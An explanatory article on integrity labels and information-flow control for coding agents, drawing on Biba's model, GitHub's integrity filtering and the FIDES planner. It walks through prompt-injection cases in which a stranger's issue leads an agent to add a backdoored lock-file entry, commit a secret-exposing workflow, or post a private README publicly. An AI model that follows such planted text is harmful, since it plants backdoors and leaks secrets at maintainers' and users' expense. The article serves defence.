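# Integrity Labels for Agent-Written Code and Commits Shaped by Untrusted Text

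## Why stopping leaks does not protect code

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks written in ordinary language. It reads and edits a project's files, runs the tests and proposes a change. On a public project, much of what it reads comes from strangers. An integrity label on a piece of data shows how far people can trust it, given the sources that shaped it. With these labels, a project can distinguish a change shaped only by its maintainers' words from one that a stranger's bug report helped shape, and treat the two differently.

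Integrity labels come from information flow control, a branch of computer security that predates language models by decades. The better-known half of that field is about keeping secrets from leaking. Coding agents need that protection too, as a case from July 2026 shows, but it gives almost no help in deciding whether a patch is safe to merge.

### From an issue to a merged commit

GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source software. Each project keeps its files and their history in a repository, and each recorded change is a commit. On a public repository, anyone with an account can open an issue (a post that reports a bug or asks for a feature) and can usually comment on it. Only people with write access, the maintainers, can change the files.

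GitHub's *Application card* describes how its own agent, Copilot cloud agent, works inside this arrangement. A maintainer assigns an issue to the agent. The service combines the issue's text with other material from the project into a prompt and sends it to a model. The agent then edits files and runs tests in a temporary environment, and pushes its commits to a branch, a parallel line of the project's history that leaves the main version unchanged. Next it opens a pull request, a proposal to bring those commits into the main branch. Reviewers comment, the agent revises, and a maintainer eventually merges or closes the pull request. After a merge, whoever installs the next version gets the change.

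Strangers can write much of what goes into that prompt, including the title and body of an issue and the comments under it. Pull requests from outsiders bring descriptions and code. Error reports can also contain a stranger's text. Forkast, a news site, describes an attack that Tenet Threat Labs disclosed in June 2026, in which coding agents followed instructions in a monitoring service's error messages. All of this is untrusted text, meaning text that someone without authority over the project could have written. Code already on the main branch doesn't count as untrusted, because a maintainer let it in.

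GitHub Next, GitHub's research group, observes in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* that most agents give equal weight to every comment, issue body and pull request description. Copilot cloud agent responds only to people with write access, but that rule doesn't limit whose text the agent follows once it starts work. In November 2025, GitHub raised the question of who gave the instructions when a maintainer assigns the agent to somebody else's issue. In practice both people did, because the maintainer chose when the agent would start and the issue's author supplied the text.

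### Labels, propagation and sinks

Information flow control addresses this by tracking where data came from. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes three steps. First, every piece of data the agent takes in gets a confidentiality label (who may learn it) and an integrity label (how far to trust it). Second, the labels travel with the data, so anything the agent derives from an untrusted input is also untrusted. Third, before each action, a policy engine, a program separate from the model, checks the labels and allows the action, blocks it or asks a human. This check happens at a sink, a place where data takes effect, such as a protected branch, a shell command or a public comment.

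The engine does not consult the model, so an attacker cannot change the label on the session (the agent's run with everything it has read so far) by persuading the model. This guarantee depends on the labels being correct. GitHub Next points out that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, whatever they post arrives with a maintainer's level of trust.

Microsoft's confidentiality example involves no attacker. Alex asks an agent to answer some unread emails. One, from Priya, previews the quarterly sales figures. Another is from Marco, who is curious but not yet cleared to see those figures. Once the agent has read both emails, it may send what it writes only to people who could have read both, which means only Alex. It therefore cannot reply to Marco without asking.

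Integrity works the other way round. The worry there is what comes in, and where it ends up: untrusted data must not flow into places that need trust. One can state both halves as a single rule about sets of tags. Write S(x) for the secrecy tags on x and I(x) for its integrity tags. Data may flow from x to y only if

S(x) ⊆ S(y) and I(x) ⊇ I(y).

Under the first condition, the destination must carry every secrecy tag the data carries. A file with a private repository's tag can go to another place with that tag but not to a public comment, which has no secrecy tags. Under the second condition, the data must carry every integrity tag the destination requires. If the main branch requires the tag "approved", a patch without that tag cannot enter it.

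The two signs point in opposite directions because each secrecy tag restricts where data can go, while each integrity tag is a credential that can let it go to more places. When an agent mixes sources, the result therefore takes the union of their secrecy tags but only the intersection of their integrity tags. A summary is confidential if any paragraph it draws on is confidential, and untrusted if any is untrusted. Security people call an untrusted result like this tainted, which means only that untrusted text had a part in it, not that it is malicious.

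### Issue 212

In an invented example, a maintainer of a public Python project asks an agent to fix a typo in the README (the project's front page) and then deal with issue 212, which reports that the parser crashes on certain input. The account that filed the issue has no history on the site. The agent reads the task and the merged code, then corrects the typo. Next, it opens issue 212 and edits three more files. The first is src/parser.py, the code that crashes. The second is uv.lock, a lock file, which lists the exact third-party packages the project installs and where to download them. The third is .github/workflows/test.yml, a workflow file, which contains commands that GitHub's servers run automatically when, for example, someone opens a pull request.

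In this example, merged code has the tags "approved" and "merged", the maintainer's task has the tag "approved", and issue 212 has no integrity tags. This simplifies GitHub Next's scale, which runs from "merged" down through "approved" and "unapproved" to "none", the level for accounts without history, with a further level for blocked users. The project's protected main branch requires "approved". Everything here is public, so there are no secrecy tags.

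| Step | Session's integrity tags afterwards | Leak rule | Integrity rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the maintainer's task | approved | passes | passes |
| Reads merged code | approved | passes | passes |
| Edits README for the main branch | approved | passes | passes |
| Reads issue 212 | none | passes | label drops |
| Edits src/parser.py for the main branch | none | passes | fails |
| Edits uv.lock for the main branch | none | passes | fails |
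| Edits .github/workflows/test.yml for the main branch | none | passes | fails |

The leak rule allows all seven steps, and a more sophisticated version would do no better. The README typo fix and the workflow edit both send public data to a public place, so their secrecy labels are identical. A policy that checks only secrecy therefore cannot block the workflow edit without also blocking the typo fix. Making the repository private would not help, because the session and the branch would then both carry the repository's tag and the rule's condition would still hold.

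The policy in Microsoft's own coding example, taken alone, has this gap. It stops an agent that has read both untrusted and private data from posting in public, but lets an agent that works only on public repositories finish without interruption. The issue 212 session works only on public data, so the policy would not interrupt it. Microsoft does name a second policy to protect integrity, under which untrusted data can never influence a consequential action, but a project has to switch it on separately.

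The edits in the last three rows fail because the label records that nobody with authority over the project has yet vouched for the text behind them. The edits may still be sound, since the reporter may be an honest user with a real crash, the fix may need a newer version of a package, and an extra test may be a good idea. A gate, which is a check outside the model, can then accept, hold or refuse each edit, and it may reasonably be stricter with protected files such as the lock file and the workflow than with the parser.

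The results in the table depend on two choices. The first was to let the session read issue 212 and lower its label for doing so, which is one of the integrity rules Kenneth Biba formulated in the 1970s. GitHub Next's system instead sets a minimum for the agent and withholds everything below it, so the agent would never have seen the issue. The second was to use finer labels than the ones Microsoft and GitHub added to GitHub's connector for agents, which mark all files and issues from public repositories as untrusted. Under that scheme, the session's label would drop as soon as it read the project's own merged code, and the typo fix would fail along with the rest.

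### The backdoor in the lock file

Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* describes a deliberate test from 2025 that was very similar to issue 212. The security firm built a small web application as a target and, acting as an outsider, opened an issue asking for Spanish and French versions. GitHub's Copilot agent, assigned the issue, opened a pull request that added the translations and a backdoor, an entry in uv.lock that pointed to a doctored copy of a legitimate package. Once a maintainer had merged the change and deployed the application, the attacker could run commands on its server.

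No secret moved between the issue and the pull request. The agent read a public post and wrote to a public repository from behind GitHub's default firewall, which GitHub describes as a protection against exfiltration. Only the integrity rule would have applied, since an edit to a lock file after a stranger's text had entered the session would have lacked the tag required on the main branch. The firm picked the lock file because programmers rarely review changes to one, so human review was weakest there.

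GitHub has since added several safeguards for the agent. Since October 2025, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025), GitHub has scanned the agent's new code for vulnerabilities with CodeQL, checked new dependencies against a database of known flaws, and searched for passwords and keys. In June 2026, GitHub extended these checks to agents from other companies, including Claude and OpenAI Codex (*Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). Since April 2026 the agent has also signed its commits, which gives confidence that the agent made them and that nobody has tampered with them, according to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026). The agent filters hidden characters out of issues and comments. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* notes that the person who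 asked for the work cannot approve the resulting pull request, so a project that requires approvals still needs a second person.

These measures are useful, but it is hard to say how many of them would have caught the 2025 backdoor. The dependency check probably would not have, because a database of known flaws has no entry for a package copy that an attacker has only recently doctored. CodeQL examines the code that the agent writes, and the backdoor was in a package that the code only installs. The signature would have been valid, because the agent did make that commit. GitHub puts a link to the session log in each commit message, so a patient reviewer can find out that the agent read a stranger's issue. But a person has to read the log, and a gate cannot act on it as it can on a label.

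One change from 2026 is an integrity rule in the full sense, though in a different product. GitHub Agentic Workflows let a team describe an automated task in plain language and have an agent run it whenever something happens in the repository. According to GitHub's *Weekly Update* (2026), since version 0.60.0, released on 17 March, agents working on public repositories see only material of "approved" integrity or better by default. An issue from an unknown account does not reach them unless someone raises its level. This is strong protection, but an agent that cannot see strangers' bug reports cannot fix the bugs in them. A maintainer can let a single issue through by endorsing it, for instance with a designated tag or an emoji reaction. The maintainer who assigned the Trail of Bits issue because it looked harmless would probably have endorsed it too.

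### When a tainted edit becomes a leak

Attackers can target workflow files as well as lock files. *Copilot or Coconspirator* describes an attack that the security researcher adnanthekhan reported to GitHub in May 2025. An outsider's issue could lead Copilot's agent to commit a workflow file, which the outsider could then trigger from an ordinary account. The workflow ran with the repository's privileges and could expose its secrets. GitHub required a maintainer to approve workflow runs that the agent triggered, but not runs that other people triggered. GitHub closed that route within days and fixed a related weakness in July.

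The harm at the end of this chain is a leak, but only the integrity rule applies when the agent edits the file. The agent did not need to hold any secret at that point. The secrets would have left later, when the workflow ran on GitHub's servers, where no check on the agent's session could detect them.

The main safeguard now is that, by default, workflows on the agent's pull requests don't run until a person with write access approves them. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting in March 2026 that lets administrators skip this approval, because waiting for it slows work down. The researcher adnanthekhan had expected developers to tire of approving runs and automate the approvals. The researcher also warned that the agent would still commit a malicious workflow if asked, even though outsiders could no longer trigger the agent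 directly.

### GitLost, where a confidentiality rule was missing

*GitLost* (Levi, 2026), published for Noma Security on 6 July, describes the reverse case. Noma's researchers used GitHub Agentic Workflows to set up an agent that started work when somebody assigned an issue, read the issue's title and body, and could reply with a comment. It could also read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. The researchers opened an issue in a public repository, as any stranger could, and the agent fetched a private repository's README and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails were supposed to prevent this but failed.

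Under the paired rule, GitLost gives the opposite result to issue 212. A comment thread on a public issue requires no integrity tags, since anyone may post there, so the integrity condition holds however tainted the session is. The secrecy condition fails because the session had read a private file and carried that repository's tag, while a public comment carries none. The agent had permission to post comments, and GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) had already listed the abuse of legitimate channels among the things to expect from an agent.

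A filter that kept the stranger's issue away from the agent would also have stopped this attack. Similar leaks would still have been possible because, as Marco's email shows, a leak does not need an attacker. A maintainer's careless request could have sent the same README to the same public thread, even if every word in the session was trusted.

When GitHub Next described its design, the system tracked secrecy tags but did not yet act on them, and GitHub Next said that integrity filtering could not prevent leaks between repositories. Forkast reported that after Levi's disclosure, GitHub updated its documentation but issued no security advisory or public statement. But the product was changing. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a pull request that a maintainer merged on 12 July, adds a setting that lets a workflow opt out of the controls on flows from private repositories to public places. A workflow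 can opt out of all these controls, or of only the check on a destination's visibility for individual servers. The pull request describes the visibility check as the default.

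## Biba's integrity rules applied to an agent session

Kenneth Biba developed his integrity rules in the 1970s for the US Air Force, which wanted a version of the time-sharing operating system Multics that could safely hold classified information. Other researchers had already worked out how to keep such information secret. Biba's report *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), written at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, deals with the danger that somebody alters the information.

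One of Biba's examples is a database of interstate transport routes. Many ordinary programs need to read it, and in a national emergency the military's logistics programs depend on it being correct. To let everyone read it, an administrator has to give it the lowest secrecy level, but the secrecy rules then allow people with the lowest clearance to change it. Biba concluded that permission to change data needed its own labels.

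Biba also separated direct sabotage from indirect sabotage, comparing the first to a knife attack and the second to poisoning someone's food. Direct sabotage means writing to a file one should not change. Indirect sabotage means supplying data or code that a trusted program then uses. The stranger who filed issue 212 cannot write to the repository, which rules out direct sabotage, but an agent that reads the issue and then edits the repository makes indirect sabotage possible.

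### Bell-LaPadula turned upside down

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula had formalised the military's secrecy rules a few years earlier. Their model gives a level to every subject (a program acting for a user) and to every object (a file or other store of data). Write sl(x) for the secrecy level of x. Then

s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s)

s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o)

Confidentiality rules are usually summarized as "no read up, no write down". A program with secret clearance can read public files but cannot write to them, because it might copy a secret into one.

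Biba's strict integrity policy reverses both inequalities. With il(x) for the integrity level of x,

s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o)

s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s)

Today, "the Biba model" usually means the policy "no read down, no write up". Under this policy, a trusted program may not read untrusted data, and an untrusted program may not change trusted data.

Another rule lets program s₁ invoke program s₂ only if il(s₂) ≤ il(s₁), so a less trusted program cannot invoke a more trusted one. This rule applies to the attack that adnanthekhan reported, in which an outsider could trigger a workflow that ran with the repository's privileges. If the outsider's account is labeled "none" and the workflow has any higher label, the outsider cannot trigger it under this rule, whatever the workflow file contains.

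Running a program counts as reading it, because its instructions come from a file. Running a test script or an installed package can therefore lower a coding agent session's integrity level even if none of its text enters the model's context.

Each of Biba's levels pairs a class, such as secret, with a set of compartments, such as logistics or budget control. One level is at least as high as another only if its class is at least as high and its compartments include all of the other's. The tags in the issue 212 example work similarly. A higher level is a larger set of tags, ⊇ replaces ≥, and the intersection of two sets replaces the lower of two levels. In GitHub Next's system, a tag also contains a repository's name, which acts like a compartment, so a maintainer of one project has no special standing in another.

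Biba proved that strict integrity blocks indirect sabotage as well as direct. Suppose one program reads o₁ and writes o₂, another reads o₂ and writes o₃, and so on until the last program, sₙ, writes oₙ₊₁. Each read requires il(sₖ) ≤ il(oₖ), and each write requires il(oₖ₊₁) ≤ il(sₖ). Putting these together gives

il(oₙ₊₁) ≤ il(sₙ) ≤ il(oₙ) ≤ … ≤ il(o₁).

The last item in the chain has a level no higher than the first. Issue 212 has the level "none" and the main branch requires "approved", so the stranger's text cannot reach the main branch through any chain of sessions, notes and intermediate files. The proof holds only if people assign the levels correctly, as the MITRE report points out.

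### Two looser rules for reading

Under the low-water-mark rule, a program may read anything, but its own level falls to match. After s reads o,

il(s) becomes min(il(s), il(o)).

The rule against writing up does not change. Biba's proof still holds because, by the time a program writes, its integrity level is no higher than that of the least trusted thing it has read.

Biba said that in practice this policy had "rather disagreeable behavior". Each read can shrink the set of files a program may change, so a program can lose access to a file it needs to finish its job and regain it only by restarting. Strict integrity is easier to recover from because a refused read leaves the program unchanged, but it makes many files inaccessible from the start.

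The ring policy, named after a protection mechanism in the Multics hardware, keeps integrity levels fixed and lets a program read anything. The program still may not write to or invoke anything above its own level. This stops direct sabotage, but the program has to guard against indirect sabotage by checking what it reads. Biba added that somebody would have to verify that the program does so.

It is hard to see how anyone could give that assurance for a language model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Zverev and colleagues showing that current models do not reliably keep instructions separate from data. Neither prompting nor fine-tuning consistently corrected this.

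The MITRE report also describes two variants that mark changes without stopping them. In one, a write always succeeds but lowers the object to the writer's level. Biba thought this poorly suited to real systems because careless programs could reduce everything to the lowest level. The other leaves integrity levels unchanged and keeps a separate "corruption level" for each object, which records the least trusted information that could have influenced it. This level is only an audit record. Biba noted that a detailed trace of what a program used could make it more precise.

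### Issue 212 under each policy

To run the session through these policies, take the levels from the earlier example. A maintainer started the session, so it begins at "approved".

Under strict integrity, the maintainer could also start the session at a lower level. Biba advised giving a program the lowest level that still lets it do its job, so the table includes a strict session that starts at "none".

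| Step | Strict, session at approved | Strict, session at none | Low-water-mark | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the maintainer's task | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Reads merged code | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| Edits README | passes | fails | passes | passes |
| Reads issue 212 | fails | passes | passes, level drops to none | passes |
| Edits src/parser.py | passes, without the issue's text | fails | fails | passes |
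| Edits uv.lock | passes, without the issue's text | fails | fails | passes |
| Edits .github/workflows/test.yml | passes, without the issue's text | fails | fails | passes |

In a strict session at "approved", the agent may make all four edits, but it never learns what input crashes the parser. If the maintainer's own task mentions a crash, the agent can look for it in the code, and any fix it finds does not depend on anything the stranger wrote. The agent would probably never attempt the edits to the lock file and the workflow.

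By contrast, a strict session at "none" can read the report, reproduce the bug and explain it, but it cannot change the main branch, even to correct the typo.

Only the low-water-mark column separates the typo fix from the edits made after the agent opened issue 212, and only because the agent happened to fix the typo first. If the agent had opened the issue at the start, all four edits would fail. The maintainer could then handle the README in a fresh session, which is the restart Biba described.

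Narisetty and colleagues apply this Biba rule to agents. In their version, reading untrusted data lowers the agent's integrity level, and an agent at a lowered level may not authorise a high-integrity action. They stress that a defence must both register the contamination and stop the action.

The ring policy lets an agent read text of any integrity level. Copilot cloud agent comes close to this policy because it responds only to people with write access but then reads whatever strangers have written in the issue. A person still has to merge the result.

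Biba's audit variant would also allow all four edits, but it would leave a record. The parser, the lock file and the workflow would each get a corruption level of "none". The README would drop one step, from "merged" to "approved", because the maintainer's task had shaped it and nobody had yet merged the result.

### The ladder in GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub Agentic Workflows uses a version of strict integrity. GitHub defines the levels as follows, based on who wrote an item and what has happened to it since.

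| Level | What has this level | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the default branch, whoever wrote them | The project's existing code |
| approved | Posts by owners, members and collaborators; pull requests from branches inside the repository; everything in a private repository; recognised bots | The maintainer's task |
| unapproved | Posts by contributors, including first-time contributors | |
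| none | Posts by accounts with no history or connection to the project | Issue 212 |
| blocked | Posts by accounts that a maintainer has blocked | |

Under Biba's model, the Air Force would have set an object's level by the damage that sabotaging it could do, and a person's level by how much the authorities trusted them. GitHub's levels for issues and comments instead come mainly from the author's relationship to the project. A maintainer can also raise or lower a single item's level by hand, for instance with a tag.

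Some of the definitions depend on where an item is rather than on who wrote it. For example, if support staff copy a customer's bug report into a private repository, the text counts as "approved" even though the customer has no authority over the project.

The maintainer sets the floor with the min-integrity setting, and the agent sees no content below it. The floor defaults to "approved" in public repositories only. In private ones, the agent sees content from every user unless the maintainer sets a floor. GitHub recommends "approved" or "merged" for workflows that change code, and "unapproved" for those that sort incoming issues. Spam detection can run at "none" if it makes no direct changes on GitHub. It then reads everything and changes nothing, as in the strict session at "none" in the table above.

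### Strict, filter and propagate

A gateway applies the floor, as GitHub's *gh-aw-mcpg* (2026) documents. It sits between the agent and the tools the agent calls through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. A component of the gateway called a guard labels the data that GitHub returns. The guard needs GitHub-specific logic to assign these labels, for example to label a collaborator's review comment "approved".

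A separate reference monitor then compares the labels as plain sets of strings, without interpreting them. The term "reference monitor" was already in use when Biba wrote. In the MITRE report, a reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering and provably enforce its policy. GitHub Next keeps its monitor small and general, so that a new data source such as Jira needs only a new guard.

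The gateway's code defines three modes, which differ in what happens when an agent tries to read something below its level. Suppose the session is at "approved" and the agent asks for a list of ten open issues. Nine come from maintainers and the tenth is issue 212.

In strict mode, the gateway blocks any access that breaks the rules, so the agent's request fails. In filter mode, it takes issue 212 out of the list and returns the other nine. In propagate mode, it returns all ten and updates the session's labels, by union for secrecy and by intersection for integrity:

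S(session) becomes S(session) ∪ S(data)

I(session) becomes I(session) ∩ I(data)

The session therefore keeps only the integrity tags that issue 212 also has, so its integrity level is "none". All three modes block a write that breaks the rules. Propagation adjusts labels only on reads, so an agent cannot use it to get a forbidden write through.

Strict mode and filter mode both implement Biba's strict integrity policy, but filter mode applies it to each item in a response. Propagate mode implements the low-water-mark rule. No mode matches the ring policy, which lets a session read untrusted data without changing the session's label.

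Strict mode is the default in the gateway's code, but production workflows appear to use filter mode. GitHub's reference does not name the mode. It says the gateway removes items below the floor before the model receives them, returns a shorter result to the agent, and logs each removal as a "DIFC_FILTERED" event (for decentralized information flow control). Only filter mode would behave like this. The log entry records the tool call, the item's author and the reason, so a maintainer can find out why an agent ignored an issue.

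Many workflows also fetch data from GitHub in setup steps before the agent starts. A separate proxy filters those requests by the same floor, but it does not apply the lists of blocked or trusted users. A maintainer can switch this proxy off, but the agent's own requests still go through the gateway.

### What happens when the agent writes

Biba's policy needs a rule for writing as well as one for reading, and GitHub Agentic Workflows departs from the textbook write rule. Its agents have only read access to GitHub. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), to open a pull request, an agent submits a structured request, and a separate job with write permission later carries it out.

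The gateway treats the channel for these requests as a "write sink", which accepts writes from agents with matching secrecy labels. The sink requires no integrity tags, so every session meets the integrity condition. If a maintainer lowered the floor to "none" so the agent could read issue 212, the gateway would accept a request containing any of the four edits.

The job that carries out requests validates the format, limits the number of operations, cleans the text, filters links, checks the target repository and resolves references to other items. These steps limit what a manipulated agent can do, but none of them compares integrity levels, so they would treat the typo fix and an edit shaped by issue 212 the same way.

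By itself, switching the gateway to propagate mode would not change this. The session's label would drop when the agent read the issue, but the label would have no effect until the sink required "approved". In practice, integrity protection therefore applies mostly to what the agent reads. For workflows with a floor of "none", GitHub advises maintainers to make sure nobody applies the output without review.

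### Memory between sessions

GitHub does enforce both of Biba's rules in the memory that agents keep between runs. Restarting a session clears its label safely only if nothing carries over, and saved notes do carry over. Without those rules, an agent that had read issue 212 could leave a note about the parser, and a later session at "approved" could act on it without opening the issue.

To prevent this, the GitHub specification gives each integrity level its own branch of the memory. A run writes only to the branch for its own level. Before a run starts, the system merges in the branches for all higher levels and resolves conflicts by keeping the more trusted version. A run at "unapproved" can read notes from "approved" and "merged" runs but not from "none" runs. The write rule is stricter than Biba's, which also lets a program write to lower levels.

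The rule against writing up is Biba's, though GitHub attributes it to Bell-LaPadula when it describes the danger as a violation of that rule. Bell-LaPadula allows writing up because adding public information to a secret file doesn't reveal any secrets.

Memory files from before this scheme have no labels. If the system finds any, it imports them at "merged", the most trusted level, even though their origin is unknown. GitHub expects this to matter little because the old caches should not match the new naming scheme.

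### Limits of the labels

GitHub Next at first only tracked secrecy labels, but they are now partly enforced. By default, the October 2026 version of the GitHub specification restricts what workflows in private repositories can send to public places. If a maintainer opts out, the compiler only issues a warning, unless it runs in a strict mode that rejects opt-outs.

A hijacked maintainer account still counts as "approved". Once somebody notices the takeover, an organisation can block the account across all its workflows by adding it to a central list. Until then, the firewall, the sandbox and the limits on output have to contain the damage.

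A maintainer can also defeat the labels by accident. Narisetty and colleagues note that labelling schemes generally treat the user's input as trusted, which fails if the user pastes in text from somewhere else. A maintainer who copied the body of issue 212 into the task would give the stranger's words the level "approved".

Copilot's own work poses a similar problem. Copilot is on the gateway's built-in list of trusted bots, and pull requests from branches inside the repository count as "approved" in any case. If Copilot cloud agent reads issue 212 and opens a pull request, the next workflow to read that pull request will treat it as "approved" too, because the level reflects the account that opened it, not what the agent had read beforehand.

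## Tracking whether untrusted text shaped an edit

A system that labels edits, rather than the accounts that proposed them, has to track untrusted text from when the agent reads it until a file changes. This is hard because the text may shape the edit without leaving a visible trace in the file.

### Influence without copying

Suppose a user reports in issue 212 that the parser crashes on an empty list and that newer packages seem to help. The agent adds a length check to a function in src/parser.py and upgrades a package in uv.lock. A search for phrases shared by the diff and the issue might find nothing. But without the issue the agent would have changed neither file, and a different report could have led it to a different function or package.

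*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of influence. In explicit propagation, some of the source's content reaches a later action, even if the model has paraphrased or translated it. In implicit control influence, the source changes whether the agent acts or which action it takes, even if none of its content appears in the result. The paper's test for control influence is whether the agent would still have taken the same action with the same arguments if neutral content had replaced the source.

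In a conventional program, control influence is fairly easy to track because each decision is a visible branch in the code. *SPA* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's plan, written as a program, before running it. When the plan reaches a condition p, the checker updates a label called pc:

pc′ = pc ⊔ λ(p)

Here λ(p) is the label of the data in the condition, and pc is the label of whatever led the program to this point. The operator ⊔ combines two labels by the rule from the previous section, so the result is untrusted if either label is. Every step inside the branch gets at least the label pc′, even if it only writes a constant.

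A language model's decisions have no such visible branch. The model reads the task, the code and the issue as one stretch of text and produces the next edit, and a statement of fact in the issue can work as an instruction. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a formal model of agent programs that tracks control as well as data. According to the paper, ignoring control gives the weakest protection exactly where data and control are interchangeable.

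### One label for the whole session

The coarsest method assumes that everything the agent has read influenced everything it does afterwards. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use it as their baseline. Its inputs are the labels on the messages in the conversation. Whenever a message arrives,

ℓ(conversation) becomes ℓ(conversation) ⊔ ℓ(message).

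Whatever the model produces next, including a tool call and all its arguments, gets the conversation's label. This is crude, but no better method is generally accepted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label propagation through language models an open problem and concludes that, for now, a system can only assume that an output has the labels of all its inputs.

For issue 212, this works like the low-water-mark rule. The README fix stays at "approved" only because the agent made it before opening the issue, and the other three edits are labeled "none".

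Microsoft ships a version of this rule as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, and its documentation illustrates the rule with an agent that triages GitHub issues. The agent has a file-writing tool for patching obvious typos, which the developer has marked as off limits when the context is untrusted. Once the agent has read an issue, the framework refuses every file write or asks a person to approve it. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be conservative, since the rest of the run stays untrusted unless someone drops the issue from the context. A developer can first run the framework with enforcement off and read the log to see what it would have blocked.

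Within one session, the rule catches all control influence, because it applies however the issue affected a later decision. It can lose track of that influence between sessions, so Costa and colleagues also label stored data. A file that a tool writes gets the combined label of the call, its arguments and everything the tool may have read. A new session that opens the edited parser then inherits the taint.

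### Hiding the text behind variables

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to avoid tainting the whole session. FIDES changes the planner, the part of an agent that passes the conversation to the model and acts on the reply. The planner keeps the conversation, one label for it, and a memory of named variables.

1. When the user sends a message, the planner adds it to the conversation and combines the labels as above.
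2. When a tool returns data, the planner compares the data's label with the conversation's. Data that would not lower the conversation's trust or raise its secrecy goes in unchanged. The planner stores any other data under a new variable name and puts only the name into the conversation, whose label stays the same. It does this field by field, so it can hide an issue's body and leave a trusted timestamp visible.
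3. When the model requests a tool call, the planner replaces any variable names in the arguments with the stored contents. The call gets the conversation's label, and each argument keeps its own.
4. A policy engine checks these labels. If the call passes, the tool runs, and its output gets the combined label of the call, the arguments and the data it may have read.

For a consequential action with arguments a₁ to aₙ, the strict policy is

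ℓ(call) ⊔ ℓ(a₁) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(aₙ) = trusted.

A looser policy checks the call and only some of its arguments. For example, the recipient of a message and the choice to send it must be trusted, but the text may come from a web page.

When the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains, it can expand the variable into the conversation, which taints the conversation. Or it can query a separate, quarantined model that has no tools and store the answer in a new variable. The planner can restrict the answer to a fixed format, such as yes or no, and FIDES then records the format in the label. A policy may let an untrusted yes-or-no answer affect a consequential action because the answer carries at most one bit.

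With this planner, the agent can fetch issue 212 and fix the README typo afterwards, because the conversation contains only a variable name in place of the issue's text. To fix the parser, the quarantined model could draft a patch from the report, and the planner could pass that draft, without seeing it, to the tool that writes src/parser.py. The call would then be trusted, but it would write untrusted contents to the file. A policy that checks only the call would accept the edit. That policy is wrong for code, because an attacker would aim to change the file's contents.

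*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), a follow-up to FIDES, points out that once the planner expands one variable without endorsement, hiding the others has no benefit. Its planner, Prudentia, knows the labels and policies in advance, so it can plan around a refusal or ask the user to endorse a piece of text when expanding it.

### What the FIDES guarantee covers

The formal guarantee is a property called explicit secrecy. Take one run of the agent and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ if two versions of the stored data agree on everything public and differ, if at all, only in secrets. The run, which started from d₁, satisfies explicit secrecy if

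g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂) for every d₂ with d₁ ≈ d₂.

In other words, replaying exactly the same calls on data with different secrets gives the same public results. The integrity version replaces "public" with "trusted" and "secret" with "untrusted".

This definition holds the sequence of calls fixed, so it leaves out any influence untrusted data had on which calls the agent made. Suppose the planner asks the quarantined model whether issue 212 calls for a newer package, and the policy accepts a yes-or-no answer. The answer is yes, and the planner runs a fixed update command that takes nothing from the issue. Replaying that command with a different issue in the store gives the same lock file, so the guarantee holds. But with a different issue, the answer might have been no, and then the agent would not have changed the lock file.

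The strict policy closes part of this gap, because the label on the call records what the planner had in view when it chose the call. The gap remains wherever a policy accepts untrusted answers because they are short. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger property, non-interference, which also covers control decisions. They rejected it as too restrictive because, for secrecy, it would mean forbidding public writes after any call that might read a secret. The integrity equivalent would forbid trusted writes after any untrusted read, which is roughly the session rule.

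Their guarantee also assumes a deterministic model, trusted user messages and correct labels, and it does not cover side channels such as timing.

### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 injection tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings. The injection tasks plant instructions in the data that the agent's tools return. The benchmark has no trust labels, so the team marked a field as untrusted if any of the planted attacks used it. They ran each planner five times on GPT-4o.

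Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the team examined and reclassified them. The session rule alone was enough to stop these attacks. FIDES's advantage was that the agent could still do more work. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

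| Planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Session label, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES's task completion rate was 8 percentage points higher than the session rule's with GPT-4o, and 16 points higher with OpenAI's reasoning model o1. It did worse on travel tasks, where many tools are allowed to run in an untrusted context, so hiding the data had no benefit. GPT-4o also sometimes handled the variables badly on these tasks.

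These results only partly apply to coding. The team reclassified some of AgentDojo's recorded successes, including attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking anything. That is reasonable for a message summary, but a patch is itself text, so altering it can be enough for an attack to succeed. The team also left the fixed answer formats out of the tested planner, so the zero result doesn't show how safe it is to trust short answers.

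"Deal with issue 212" most resembles what Costa and colleagues call a data-dependent task, where the right next step depends on what the untrusted text contains. Such tasks made up 5% of the office set but about 43% of the banking and Slack sets. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the policy blocked those tasks as intended.

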